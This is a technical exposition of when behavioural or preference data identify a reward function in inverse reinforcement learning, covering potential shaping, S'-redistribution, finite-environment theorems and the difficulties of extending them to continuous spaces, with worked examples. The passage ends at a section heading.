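# Identifying reward functions in continuous and very large environments: which finite results carry over

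## What it means for data to determine a reward function

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from data about behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent takes, and the agent's task is to collect a high total. Engineers use reward learning when they cannot write a suitable function by hand, as with driving in traffic. Some methods, called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), start from records of what an expert did. Others start from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. The problem is older than the machine-learning literature. Kalman asked in 1964 whether someone who observes an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of its quadratic cost (recounted in Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*). Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s to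 infer utility functions from choices.

Data usually do not determine a unique reward function. Two different reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour, in which case more demonstrations reduce sampling error but cannot distinguish between the two. To study identifiability, one assumes unlimited data and works out how much of the reward remains undetermined.

### The model

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability P(s'|s,a) of moving to state s' after action a in state s, a distribution for the first state, a reward R(s,a,s') and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses this setting with finite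 S and A. Much of the finite theory comes from that paper and one by Cao and colleagues.

The discount factor fixes how much a delayed reward counts. A trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … has the return

G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10. The value function V_π(s) = E_π[G | s₀ = s] is the return an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. A close relative, the Q-function, fixes the first action as well:

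Q_π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ(P_aV_π)(s).

Here r(s,a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and P_a is the transition operator, which turns a function of the state into its expected value one step after action a. In every state, an optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q-value.

The occupancy measure records where a policy spends its time, with later visits counting for less. For a set C of state-action pairs,

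d_π(C) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr_π((sₜ,aₜ) ∈ C).

The factor 1 − γ gives the occupancy measure d_π a total mass of 1. The expected return is the average of r under d_π, divided by 1 − γ, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under every reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the formula for single pairs (s,a). When states are continuous, the formula has to be applied to sets of pairs instead, because each single state may have probability zero.

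One more agent matters throughout. An entropy-regularised agent maximises the expected sum of γᵗ[r(sₜ,aₜ) + λH(π(·|sₜ))], where H(π) = −Σ π log π measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices and λ > 0 sets how much the agent gains from spreading them. Cao and colleagues derive its policy:

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), with V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

Q and V both include the future entropy bonuses. If an agent chooses between two actions whose Q-values differ by 1, it picks the worse one about 27% of the time when λ = 1 and about once in 22,000 choices when λ = 0.1. With a continuum of actions, the policy becomes a density and the sum becomes an integral. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses a finite-horizon version of this continuous form.

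The letter β has a different meaning in each of these papers. It stands for the discount factor in Kang, the entropy weight λ in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and 1/λ in Skalse and colleagues.

### Three kinds of data

The first kind of data is exactly optimal behaviour, in which the agent always takes a best action. The observer looks for rewards that would make the observed actions best. The set of all such rewards, called the feasible set, is large. Cao and colleagues point out that an optimal agent will typically use a single action in each state, and that its choice does not vary smoothly with the reward, so most small changes to the reward do not change the data. A constant reward makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour unless the observer also assumes that the agent would use all of its best actions.

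Randomised near-optimal behaviour carries more information. An entropy-regularised agent gives every action some probability, and the ratios of those probabilities show how much better one action is than another:

λ log(π(a|s)/π(a'|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a').

Only differences between the Q-values of actions appear on the right-hand side, so raising the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount leaves the policy unchanged. This is the source of the ambiguity that *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) characterises. Economists derive the same choice probabilities from a different model, in which the agent is a perfect optimiser whose rewards include a private random shock at each step. Kang proves that if the shocks come from a suitably scaled Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the two models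 cannot be told apart using observed states and actions. A third variant, the Boltzmann-rational agent, applies the same exponential rule to the ordinary optimal Q-values, without the entropy bonuses.

In the third kind of data a judge looks at two trajectories, or two finite pieces of trajectory, and picks the better one. The usual model makes the judge more reliable when the gap in return is wide:

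Pr(judge prefers ζ₂ to ζ₁) = exp(βG(ζ₂)) / (exp(βG(ζ₁)) + exp(βG(ζ₂))).

The exact probability determines the gap G(ζ₂) − G(ζ₁). A judge who never errs reveals only the order of the two returns, so their answers don't distinguish a gap of 0.01 from a gap of 100.

### Groups of rewards that produce the same data

Skalse and colleagues describe all of these cases in the same way, treating a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data the source would generate in the limit, such as a policy or a table of comparison probabilities. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group when f(R₁) = f(R₂). These groups partition the space of all reward functions, and this partition is called the invariance partition of f. A learner with unlimited data and a correct model of f can find the right group but has no evidence for choosing within it. The data identify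 the reward up to a set of changes when those changes lead from any reward to exactly the other members of its group. If every group has one member, the data determine the reward uniquely.

A simple example has one state and two actions, with rewards x and y, so each reward function is a point in the plane. Data from an optimal agent that uses all its best actions split the plane into three groups: x > y, x < y and x = y. An entropy-regularised agent reveals more in this example, because how often it chooses the worse action depends on the difference in reward. Its data determine x − y, so the groups are diagonal lines, and (3, 1) is on the same line as (103, 101). Noisy comparisons of infinite trajectories yield the same lines, since adding a constant to both rewards raises every return equally. If the data also include comparisons of one-step pieces with an empty piece, whose return is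 0, the probabilities determine x and y separately, and each group is a single point.

Whether leftover ambiguity does harm depends on what the reward is for. Let g be the function that takes a reward and returns the thing someone wants from it, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that use when

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂),

or in other words when each group of f lies inside a single group of g. Someone who learns x − y can choose the better action without knowing either number. Someone who must decide whether to run the process at all, when stopping pays 0, cannot: (3, 1) and (−97, −99) lie on the same line, and the first is worth running while the second is not. There is also no way to win back lost information by further computation. As Skalse and colleagues note, anything one can compute from an object is at least as ambiguous as the object itself.

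All of this assumes that f correctly describes how the data were generated. Real demonstrators are seldom exactly optimal or exactly Boltzmann-rational, and Skalse and colleagues list this as a limitation of their results.

### Potential shaping and S'-redistribution

Two changes to a reward recur in nearly every identifiability theorem. The first is potential shaping, which Skalse and colleagues credit to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). It adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s', where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. For example, if γ = 0.9 and states A and B have potentials Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10, shaping adds 9 to the reward for moving from A to B and subtracts 10 from the reward for moving from B to A.

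| Step | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 10 − 0 | 9 |
| B to A | 0.9 × 0 − 10 | −10 |
| B to B | 0.9 × 10 − 10 | −1 |
| A to A | 0.9 × 0 − 0 | 0 |

Despite their size, these changes create no net incentive to enter B, because later losses cancel the bonus of 9. A path that moves from A to B and straight back gains 9, then loses 10 one step later, which is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9. A path that moves to B and stays gains 9, then loses 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. The changes add 0 to the total discounted reward of every infinite path from A and subtract 10 from that of every infinite path from B.

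The reason is that the terms cancel in sequence. After n steps the total addition is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), since each intermediate potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus. As n grows the first part goes to zero, because a function on finitely many states has a largest value and γⁿ shrinks. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the path began and on nothing the agent did afterwards. All Q-values in a state s therefore fall by the same Φ(s), and neither an optimal agent nor an entropy-regularised one behaves differently. Over a short stretch the cancellation is incomplete: after one step from A, a path now in B is 9 ahead of a path still in A, so comparisons of short pieces can detect shaping that behaviour conceals. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case, with Φ the same everywhere. (Kang writes shaping with the opposite sign, which describes the same family,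 since Φ can be any function.)

S'-redistribution changes how the reward depends on the state where a step ends, without changing the expected reward for any state and action. Suppose that in both A and B the agent can wait, which leaves it in place and gives a reward of 1, or jump, which takes it to A or B with probability one half each. The true reward for a jump is 2 wherever it lands, while a second reward function gives 4 for landing in A and 0 for landing in B. The expected reward for a jump is 2 under both, so they give the same Q-functions and the same policies derived from them. The definition also allows any reward for impossible steps. This ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on s and a.

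### When the environment changes

Any reward in the right group is enough to imitate the agent where it was observed. Predicting what the agent will do elsewhere is harder. Cao and colleagues appeal to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules fails when it is used to judge a new policy. The underlying reward carries over to new settings, provided one has found the right one.

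Suppose the jumping agent's environment changes so that a jump lands in B nine times out of ten. The true reward for jumping is still 2, but the expected redistributed reward is now 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, less than the 1 for waiting. An agent trained on the redistributed reward will therefore wait forever and collect a true return of 10 when 20 was available. Nobody could have predicted this from data on choices in the old environment. Skalse and colleagues prove a more severe result. Wherever the transition probabilities differ between the two environments, a redistribution that was undetectable in the first can produce any expected rewards in the second.

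Shaping is safer, though not entirely safe. The cancellation holds along each path and doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so a shaping term attached to actual steps stays harmless when those probabilities change. But it does depend on the discount factor. If the added rewards from the table stay fixed and γ drops to 0.5, the path that moves from A to B and stays there gains 9 − 1 = 8, which is a real incentive to take it. And if the learner stores rewards as r(s,a), the shaping term becomes γ(P_aΦ)(s) − Φ(s), which contains the old transition probabilities and generally stops cancelling under new ones.

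### Finite, countable, continuous and very large spaces

With finitely many states and actions, a reward function is a finite table of numbers, every potential has a largest value, and an observer who waits long enough can estimate a policy by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. In a countably infinite state space, such as the possible lengths of a queue with no upper limit, we can still sum over states, but a potential may have no largest value. It can grow so fast along a path that γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not tend to zero.

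In a continuous space, such as the positions and velocities of a robot arm, counting also fails because the same state may never occur twice. Changing the reward on a set of probability zero doesn't affect the data, so we even have to define what it means for two rewards to be equal. Cao and colleagues remark that their finite results largely carry over to continuous settings, with essentially the same proofs and some technical care. Skalse and colleagues leave continuous MDPs to future work. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for general state and action spaces with bounded rewards and a finite horizon, behaviour identifies the reward up to shaping and changes on sets of probability zero.

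Spaces that are finite but too large to list raise a different difficulty. A screen of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states. The finite theorems still hold there, since their proofs require only that the number of states is finite. But they assume the policy is known in every state, and no data set will contain more than a tiny fraction of them. A learner must therefore assume something about how rewards in states it has seen relate to rewards in states it has not.

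## What is proved for finite environments

### Shaping

The oldest of the finite theorems is that potential shaping does not change which policies are optimal, for any potential Φ and any transition probabilities. Ng, Harada and Russell proved it in 1999, and Skalse and colleagues extend their calculation to non-optimal policies.

One proof is the cancelling sum from the previous section. Another uses the Bellman equation, a condition that ties each Q-value to the Q-values one step later. For an optimal agent it is

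Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s') + γ max_b Q(s',b)].

If we replace R by the shaped reward and Q by Q − Φ in the Bellman equation, the terms in Φ(s') cancel inside the expectation and both sides fall by Φ(s), so Q − Φ solves the shaped equation. To conclude that Q − Φ is the optimal Q-function for the shaped reward, we also need the solution to be unique. If there were two solutions, with D the largest gap between them at any state and action, one step of the equation would shrink every gap to at most γD, so D ≤ γD and D = 0. Skalse and colleagues use the same argument from uniqueness for the entropy-regularised agent, with λ log Σ exp(·/λ) in place of the maximum. Both proofs need S to be finite, the first so that the potential is bounded and the second so that a largest gap exists.

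Shaping is harmless in every environment, but in any particular environment, other changes to the reward are usually harmless too. Cao and colleagues point out that when the transition probabilities are fixed, shaping terms do not account for all the rewards consistent with a given policy. For instance, if an optimal agent never takes an action, lowering the reward for that action does not change the agent's behavior. Listing all the harmless changes requires a fixed environment and a model of how the agent chooses.

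### Every reward behind one randomised policy

Cao and colleagues give such a list for the entropy-regularised agent, with rewards that depend on state and action. The observer knows the transition probabilities, γ, λ and a policy π that gives every action positive probability. By their Theorem 1, for any function v of the state whatsoever there is exactly one reward,

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ(P_a v)(s),

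under which π is the agent's optimal policy and v is its value function.

Part of this result follows by rearrangement. The agent's policy satisfies λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γ(P_aV)(s). Solving for f gives the formula with v = V, so every reward that could produce the policy has this form. The converse is harder. We must check whether, for any choice of v, an agent with the reward f defined by the formula has v as its value function.

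Let V be its true value function and set g = (V − v)/λ. Substituting f into V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) gives

exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γ(P_a g)(s)).

Now take a state at which g attains its minimum m. Since (P_a g)(s) is an average of values of g, it is at least m. Every exponential on the right is therefore at least exp(γm), and so is their weighted average. This gives m ≥ γm, and because γ < 1, m cannot be negative. At a state where g attains its maximum M, the same reasoning gives M ≤ γM, so M cannot be positive. Hence g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the policy formula returns π. (Cao and colleagues reach the two inequalities through Jensen's inequality, but this cruder bound is enough.)

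The proof uses the finiteness of S to pick a state that attains the minimum and another that attains the maximum. On an infinite set, either state may fail to exist. Worse, if g has no upper bound, then M is infinite and M ≤ γM holds trivially.

The waiting and jumping environment from the previous section, in which a jump lands in A or B with equal probability, makes the ambiguity concrete. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and suppose the agent chooses by a fair coin in both states. Two choices of v give these rewards:

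| Choice of v | A, wait | A, jump | B, wait | B, jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| v(A) = 0, v(B) = 10 | −0.69 | −5.19 | 0.31 | 4.81 |

In the second row, the reward for jumping from A is 4.5 lower than for waiting. But jumping leads to B half the time, and B is worth 10, so 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 offsets the loss. An observer of the coin flips can't tell whether the agent finds all four options equally good or is accepting a lower reward now for a gain later.

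Cao and colleagues explain the size of the ambiguity by counting. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward is a list of |S||A| numbers. The policy has only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves |S| free values, one for each v(s). The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward λ log π(a|s) and describes an agent that is indifferent to which state it reaches. Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly make the equivalent assumption when they treat the probability of an action as proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. Theorem 1 guarantees that such methods find a reward consistent with the policy, but gives no reason to think that it is the agent's reward.

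### Adding a second environment

Suppose a second entropy-regularised agent has the same reward and the same λ, but a different discount factor γ̃ or different transition operators P̃_a. Its policy π̃ has a value function ṽ of its own. Since both agents face one reward, the two versions of the formula must agree:

λ log(π(a|s)/π̃(a|s)) = ṽ(s) − v(s) + γ(P_a v)(s) − γ̃(P̃_a ṽ)(s).

The left side is known. There is one linear equation for each state and action, |S||A| in all, and there are only 2|S| unknowns. Some freedom always survives, since adding a constant c to v and (1 − γ)c/(1 − γ̃) to ṽ leaves every equation true. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if the equations

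w(s) − γ(P_a w)(s) = w̃(s) − γ̃(P̃_a w̃)(s) for all s and a

have no solutions except those in which w or w̃ is constant. Under this condition their Theorem 2 leaves two possibilities. Either no single reward explains both policies, or the policies determine the reward up to an added constant.

In the waiting and jumping example, changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 is enough. The equations for waiting give 0.1w(s) = 0.5w̃(s), so w̃ = 0.2w. Substituting this into the equations for jumping shows that w(s) equals the average of w over A and B in both states, so w is constant. The two rewards in the table now lead to different behaviour. With γ = 0.5, an agent with the constant reward still chooses by coin flip, while an agent with the other reward waits in A about 93.5% of the time and jumps from B equally often. It mostly waits in A because the future gain from jumping is now too small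 to make jumping as attractive as waiting.

A second environment helps the observer only if actions in it have sufficiently varied consequences. If the agent's actions don't affect its next state in either environment, neither P_a nor P̃_a depends on a. The condition is then |S| equations in 2|S| unknowns. For any w, one can solve for a matching w̃, so the second environment doesn't reduce the ambiguity in v.

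Cao and colleagues illustrate both theorems with a randomly generated environment of 10 states and 5 actions, with λ = 1. They assume that the policy and the transition probabilities are known exactly, so there is no sampling error. Starting from six random initialisations, they use gradient descent to search for a reward and a value function that reproduce the policy. With one policy, for γ = 0.95, the fitted policy matches the true one to within a few ten-thousandths, but the fitted rewards differ from the true reward. This is expected from the count above, because 40 independent observations for 50 unknown rewards leave 10 values free.

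They then add the policy of an agent with the same reward and γ = 0.25. All six runs now recover the reward up to a constant, with some numerical error that they attribute to the optimiser. The errors in the reward are about a tenth of those from a single policy, even though the fit to the policies is looser than before, with discrepancies in the thousandths. A close match to observed behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether a method has found the right reward. They tried only one environment, so the experiment does not establish how often two discount factors would be enough in practice.

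### Finite horizons

A deadline can partly substitute for a second environment in identifying the reward. Suppose the agent acts for T steps and then collects a known terminal reward. If the running reward may change from one step to the next, the deadline does not help. Cao and colleagues show that the observer can then choose a new arbitrary function v(t,s) for every time t before the end. If the reward function stays the same at every step, much more is recoverable, because the cancelling sum for shaping stops at step T. The term γᵀΦ(s_T), which vanishes on an infinite horizon, remains in the total and gives the agent a reason to finish where Φ is high. The observer therefore fails to detect a potential only if the agent cannot influence its expected final value.

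In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) work out when this is enough in deterministic environments. Their agent maximizes reward plus entropy and starts in a known state. Because transitions are deterministic, the agent in effect chooses a whole path, with probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward. The observed path frequencies therefore reveal every path's total reward up to a common constant, which Kim and colleagues call weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means recovering the reward of each state-action pair, again up to a common constant.

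To get individual rewards from path totals, one solves a system of linear equations. In the simplest case, γ = 1, each path gives one equation whose coefficients count how often the path visits each state-action pair. The system has a unique solution when its rank is |S||A|. Kim and colleagues turn this rank condition into a condition on the graph whose nodes are state-action pairs and whose arrows are possible transitions. If every node can reach every other, a sufficiently long horizon gives strong identifiability exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. If some starting node can reach all nodes in exactly T₀ steps, a horizon of 2T₀ or more is long enough.

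Identification can fail in a periodic graph. Suppose an agent must alternate between two groups of states. If we add c to all rewards in one group and subtract c/γ from all rewards in the other, the changes cancel over each successive pair of steps. At any given time every path is in the same group, so all paths from the starting state gain the same total. If even one state has an arrow back to itself, the agent no longer has to alternate. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist inferring a mouse's preferences from its route through a maze to let the mouse stand still. They also give an algorithm that tests for aperiodicity in time proportional to the number of arrows.

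With random transitions, even the path totals can stay hidden. In a counterexample from Kim and colleagues, the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does, and one state pays 10 more than all the others. The agent can't make that state any more likely, so it acts uniformly at random, just as it would under a constant reward. Paths through the better state are still worth more. Kim and colleagues left the stochastic case open, and Cao and colleagues take it up in a later version of their paper, using two conditions:

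- **Full access.** Starting from the initial state, every state has positive probability of being the agent's location at the last decision.
- **Full action-rank.** For each sequence of actions, write down the expected discounted number of visits to each state over the T steps. Among these lists there are |S| linearly independent ones.

Their Theorem 4 shows that these two conditions together are enough to determine a reward that doesn't vary with time, up to a constant, if one exists. If the environment has full access but lacks full action-rank, the reward remains ambiguous. Their Theorem 3 shows that access at some horizon is always necessary. The uniformly random environment fails the rank condition as badly as possible, because every sequence of actions produces the same list.

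Cao and colleagues give a small deterministic example that satisfies the rank condition. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B, so there are cycles of coprime lengths 2 and 3. On a horizon of 7 with γ = 1, three of the available paths have visit counts (3, 2, 2), (3, 3, 1) and (4, 3, 0) for A, B and C. These vectors are linearly independent, so the rank is 3, as required. More generally, suppose a deterministic environment has cycles of coprime lengths m and n through the initial state, and every state lies within d steps of the initial state. Then any horizon of at least d + mn is long enough. The same bound holds with random transitions if every state has as many actions with linearly independent effects as it has possible next states.

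These results rely heavily on S being finite. With finitely many actions and deterministic transitions, an agent can reach only finitely many states in T steps, so if S is infinite, no finite horizon gives full access.

### What other data leave undetermined

Skalse and colleagues let the reward also depend on the next state and consider many more kinds of data. In their results, a step is impossible if it has probability zero after the given state and action, and unreachable if no possible trajectory from a starting state includes it. A positive rescaling multiplies every reward by the same positive constant. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories, and a judge compares lotteries by their expected returns.

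| Data | What stays undetermined | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Q-function of a known policy, optimal Q-function, or Q-function with entropy bonuses | S'-redistribution | 3.1 |
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action, or the set of all optimal policies | Optimality-preserving changes (defined below) | 3.2 |
| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised agent | S'-redistribution and shaping | 3.3 |
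| Trajectories of those two agents | The same, and rewards of unreachable steps | 3.4 |
| Trajectories of an agent that uses every optimal action | Changes that keep the same actions optimal in the states it visits | 3.6 |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with Φ = 0 at every starting state, and rewards of unreachable steps | 3.7 |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory pieces | Rewards of impossible steps | 3.8 |
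| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and rewards of unreachable steps | 3.9 |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectory pieces | Depends on the environment: at least positive rescaling and rewards of impossible steps | 3.10 (bounds) |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least positive rescaling, shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and rewards of unreachable steps | 3.11 (lower bound) |
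| Noiseless comparisons of lotteries | Exactly the three changes in the row above | 3.12 |

In the rows on comparisons, "noisy" means that the judge follows the exponential model from the previous section. The extra information in noisy answers depends on that model being exactly right.

The Q-function row follows from the Bellman equation. Given Q and the policy, subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state from Q(s,a) leaves the expected reward of the step. Q depends on the reward only through this expectation, so it does not determine how the reward varies with the next state. The Boltzmann-rational agent's policy determines only differences between Q-values. Its most frequent action in each state is also the best one, so λ log(π(a|s)/max_b π(b|s)) equals the Q-value of a minus that of the best action. Adding V(s) − γ(P_aV)(s) gives the expected reward. V is arbitrary, which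 leaves the same |S| free values as in Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues.

Optimal behaviour leaves far more open. Skalse and colleagues call a change from R₁ to R₂ optimality-preserving if there is a function Ψ of the state such that

E[R₂(s,a,s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s) for all s and a,

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. To construct such a reward, choose any Ψ you like, give the optimal actions just enough reward to reach Ψ(s), and let every other action fall short by any positive amount. Every state has at least one optimal action, so Ψ is the larger side of the inequality with equality attained somewhere. That is the Bellman equation for R₂, and Ψ must be its optimal value function. The existence of an optimal action in every state comes from the finiteness of A. If each state has a single best action, the construction has |S| free values in Ψ and |S|(|A| − 1) free shortfalls.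 The total is |S||A|, as many as the expected rewards themselves, so the data impose inequalities and no equations.

How much noiseless comparisons of pieces reveal about the reward depends on the environment, because ties can carry numerical information. Skalse and colleagues construct an environment with one state and two actions, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives the same return as taking the second action once. This tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards and leaves only their common scale unknown. In another environment, the agent moves from one state to a second and stays there. The first step has a positive reward and every later step has zero reward. Comparisons in this environment reveal only the sign of the first reward. In this extreme case, the judge's answers stay the same under any change that preserves the order of the rewards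 and keeps zero rewards at zero.

Ordinal information of this kind may not be enough to find an optimal policy when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, a gamble gives 3 or 0 with equal probability, and no further reward follows. If we change the 3 to 1.5, every noiseless comparison of trajectory pieces stays the same, but the gamble's expected reward falls from 1.5 to 0.75, so the safe action becomes the better one. Comparing the two actions as lotteries would reveal the change. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the other sources in the table are enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment where the data was collected.

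By Theorem 4.1 of Skalse and colleagues, if each of two data sources determines something about the reward that the other does not, the two together leave less undetermined than either alone. Q-functions and exact returns are such a pair. On reachable steps, a change to the reward that alters neither must be a shaping term, with potential Φ, whose expected value is zero for every state and action. Then Φ(s) = γ(P_aΦ)(s) for every reachable s and every action a. At a reachable state where |Φ| is largest, this gives |Φ| ≤ γ|Φ|, so Φ is zero at every reachable state. An observer with both kinds of data therefore knows the reward of every reachable step.

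### Moving to new dynamics

Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues makes precise the previous section's warning about S'-redistribution under new transition probabilities. For any reward R₁, any two sets of transition probabilities τ₁ and τ₂, and any table of numbers L(s,a), there is a reward R₂ that differs from R₁ only by S'-redistribution under τ₁, but has expected reward L(s,a) under τ₂ for every state and action where τ₁ and τ₂ differ.

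The proof takes one state and action at a time and treats the rewards for the possible next states as unknowns. These must satisfy two linear equations: their average under τ₁ must equal the original expected reward, and their average under τ₂ must equal L(s,a). Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, because both sum to one, so the equations are independent and always have a solution. In the previous section's example, the chance of landing in B rose from one half to nine tenths. If the reward is −120.5 for landing in A and 124.5 for landing in B, the expected reward for jumping is 100 in the new environment and still 2 in the old one.

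Those numbers are extreme, and smaller changes in the dynamics require even more extreme ones. If the probability of landing in B rises from 0.5 to 0.51, then shifting the expected reward by 1 requires a gap of 100 between the two landing rewards. An observer who knows a bound on the absolute value of the rewards therefore also knows that the expected reward can change by at most twice that bound times the probability that has shifted between next states. The theorem assumes no such bound.

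Policies can be computed from Q-functions, so they have the same problem, as do trajectories sampled from policies. Noisy comparisons of trajectory pieces avoid it because they determine the reward of every step possible in the old environment. In the new environment, the reward is undetermined only for steps that were impossible in the old one.

All of this requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward is a function of s and a alone, its expected value is the same under τ₁ and τ₂, and S'-redistribution changes nothing. Skalse and colleagues add in an appendix that such rewards usually admit fewer shaping transformations, because γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on s'. But this doesn't reduce the ambiguity for policies. Averaging the shaping term over next states gives γ(P_aΦ)(s) − Φ(s), which depends only on s and a, and adding it to the reward leaves the policy unchanged for any Φ.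 This is why Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues has |S| free values even though its rewards don't depend on the next state. Restricting rewards to states and actions therefore removes the unlimited error of Theorem 4.2 but leaves a smaller one, because the averaged term can still cause errors in a new environment, as the previous section noted.

### When two rewards rank every policy alike

An imperfect optimiser may not find the best policy, so a learner who will use one may also need the learned reward to rank suboptimal policies correctly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in a given environment two rewards put all policies in the same order of expected return if and only if they differ by shaping, S'-redistribution and positive rescaling.

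One direction is easy, since shaping subtracts the same amount from the return of every policy, S'-redistribution changes no return, and positive rescaling keeps the order. For the converse, recall that the expected return of a policy is the average of r under its occupancy measure, divided by 1 − γ. In a finite environment, the occupancy measures form a convex set with finitely many corners. Two linear functions can only put all the points of a convex set in the same order if, on that set, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So there is a c > 0 for which the reward r₂ − cr₁ gives every policy the same return. Under such a reward no action is ever better than another, and Q(s,a) = V(s) in every state the agent can reach. Hence r₂ − cr₁ equals V(s) − γ(P_aV)(s), which is a shaping term with Φ = −V, averaged over next states. Any remaining difference between the full rewards,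 as functions of the next state, is S'-redistribution. (If some states are unreachable, the ranking says nothing about the rewards there.)

Having the same optimal policies is a much weaker relation. With one state and three actions, the rewards (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2) have the same optimal action but rank the other two in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards have the same optimal policies exactly when they differ by an optimality-preserving change, which matches the table's entry for optimal policies.

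The catalogue and the ranking theorem together imply that the policy of an entropy-regularised or Boltzmann-rational agent is enough to rank every policy in the environment where the agent acted. The agent's policy leaves only shaping and S'-redistribution undetermined, and neither affects the ranking. The ranking can be recovered even if λ is unknown, because that adds only an unknown positive scale. Perfectly optimal demonstrations identify the best policies but not the order of the rest.

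## Choosing the state space, the class of rewards and the sense of equality

In a finite environment, every state has a best action, every reward has an expected value, two rewards are equal when their tables match, and entropy is a sum over actions. In a continuous environment, each of these needs a chosen definition or condition, and two reasonable choices can give opposite answers about whether the data determine the reward.

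The researchers who proved the finite theorems differ in how much they claim about extending them. Cao and colleagues expect most of their results to transfer, but don't list where "technical care" is needed. They do work through one continuous problem, with a real-valued state and action, linear dynamics with Gaussian noise, and a quadratic reward.

Skalse promises less in his doctoral thesis (2025), which shares its title with the paper by Skalse and Abate. He again assumes finite S and A and leaves continuous environments to future work. He adds that lifting the assumption also requires generalising his chapter on comparing rewards, which contains the theorem on when two rewards rank all policies the same way. On a continuous space, a proof of that theorem can no longer rely on the set of occupancy measures having finitely many corners.

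### Spaces on which optimal behaviour exists

Suppose an agent's only decision is to pick a number a strictly between 0 and 1, and it receives a as its reward. No choice is best, because a larger one is always available. No agent is exactly optimal for this reward, so there are no data from an optimal agent to learn from. Adding the endpoints 0 and 1 to the action set gives this reward a best action, but some other rewards still lack one. An example is the reward that equals a for a < 1 and zero for a = 1.

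Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, give conditions that rule out such cases. They begin with Borel spaces, a family broad enough to include finite sets, countable sets, intervals and the whole of Euclidean space. (Formally, a Borel space is a Borel subset of a complete, separable metric space.) They then assume three things:

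- The states and the actions form compact sets, which in Euclidean space means closed and bounded.
- The expected value of any continuous function of the next state varies continuously with s and a, and a Lipschitz version of the same condition holds.
- The reward is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. (They write costs to minimise where this text has rewards to maximise.)

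Under these conditions some policy attains the best possible expected return.

The continuous problem that Cao and colleagues solve does not meet these conditions. Its state and action range over the whole real line, where a quadratic reward is unbounded. They assume directly that the agent cannot obtain an infinite expected reward.

An entropy-regularised agent can have a policy even when no action is best, provided the integral of exp(Q(s,a)/λ) over all actions is finite, because its policy is exp(Q(s,a)/λ) divided by that integral. If the actions fill the real line and the reward is bounded, the integral is infinite and the agent has no policy. For example, an indifferent agent would have to choose uniformly from the whole real line, which is impossible. To avoid this, one can restrict the actions to a bounded set, replace the length element da by a measure with finite total mass, or let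 the reward fall towards minus infinity for extreme actions, as the quadratic reward does.

### Which functions count as rewards

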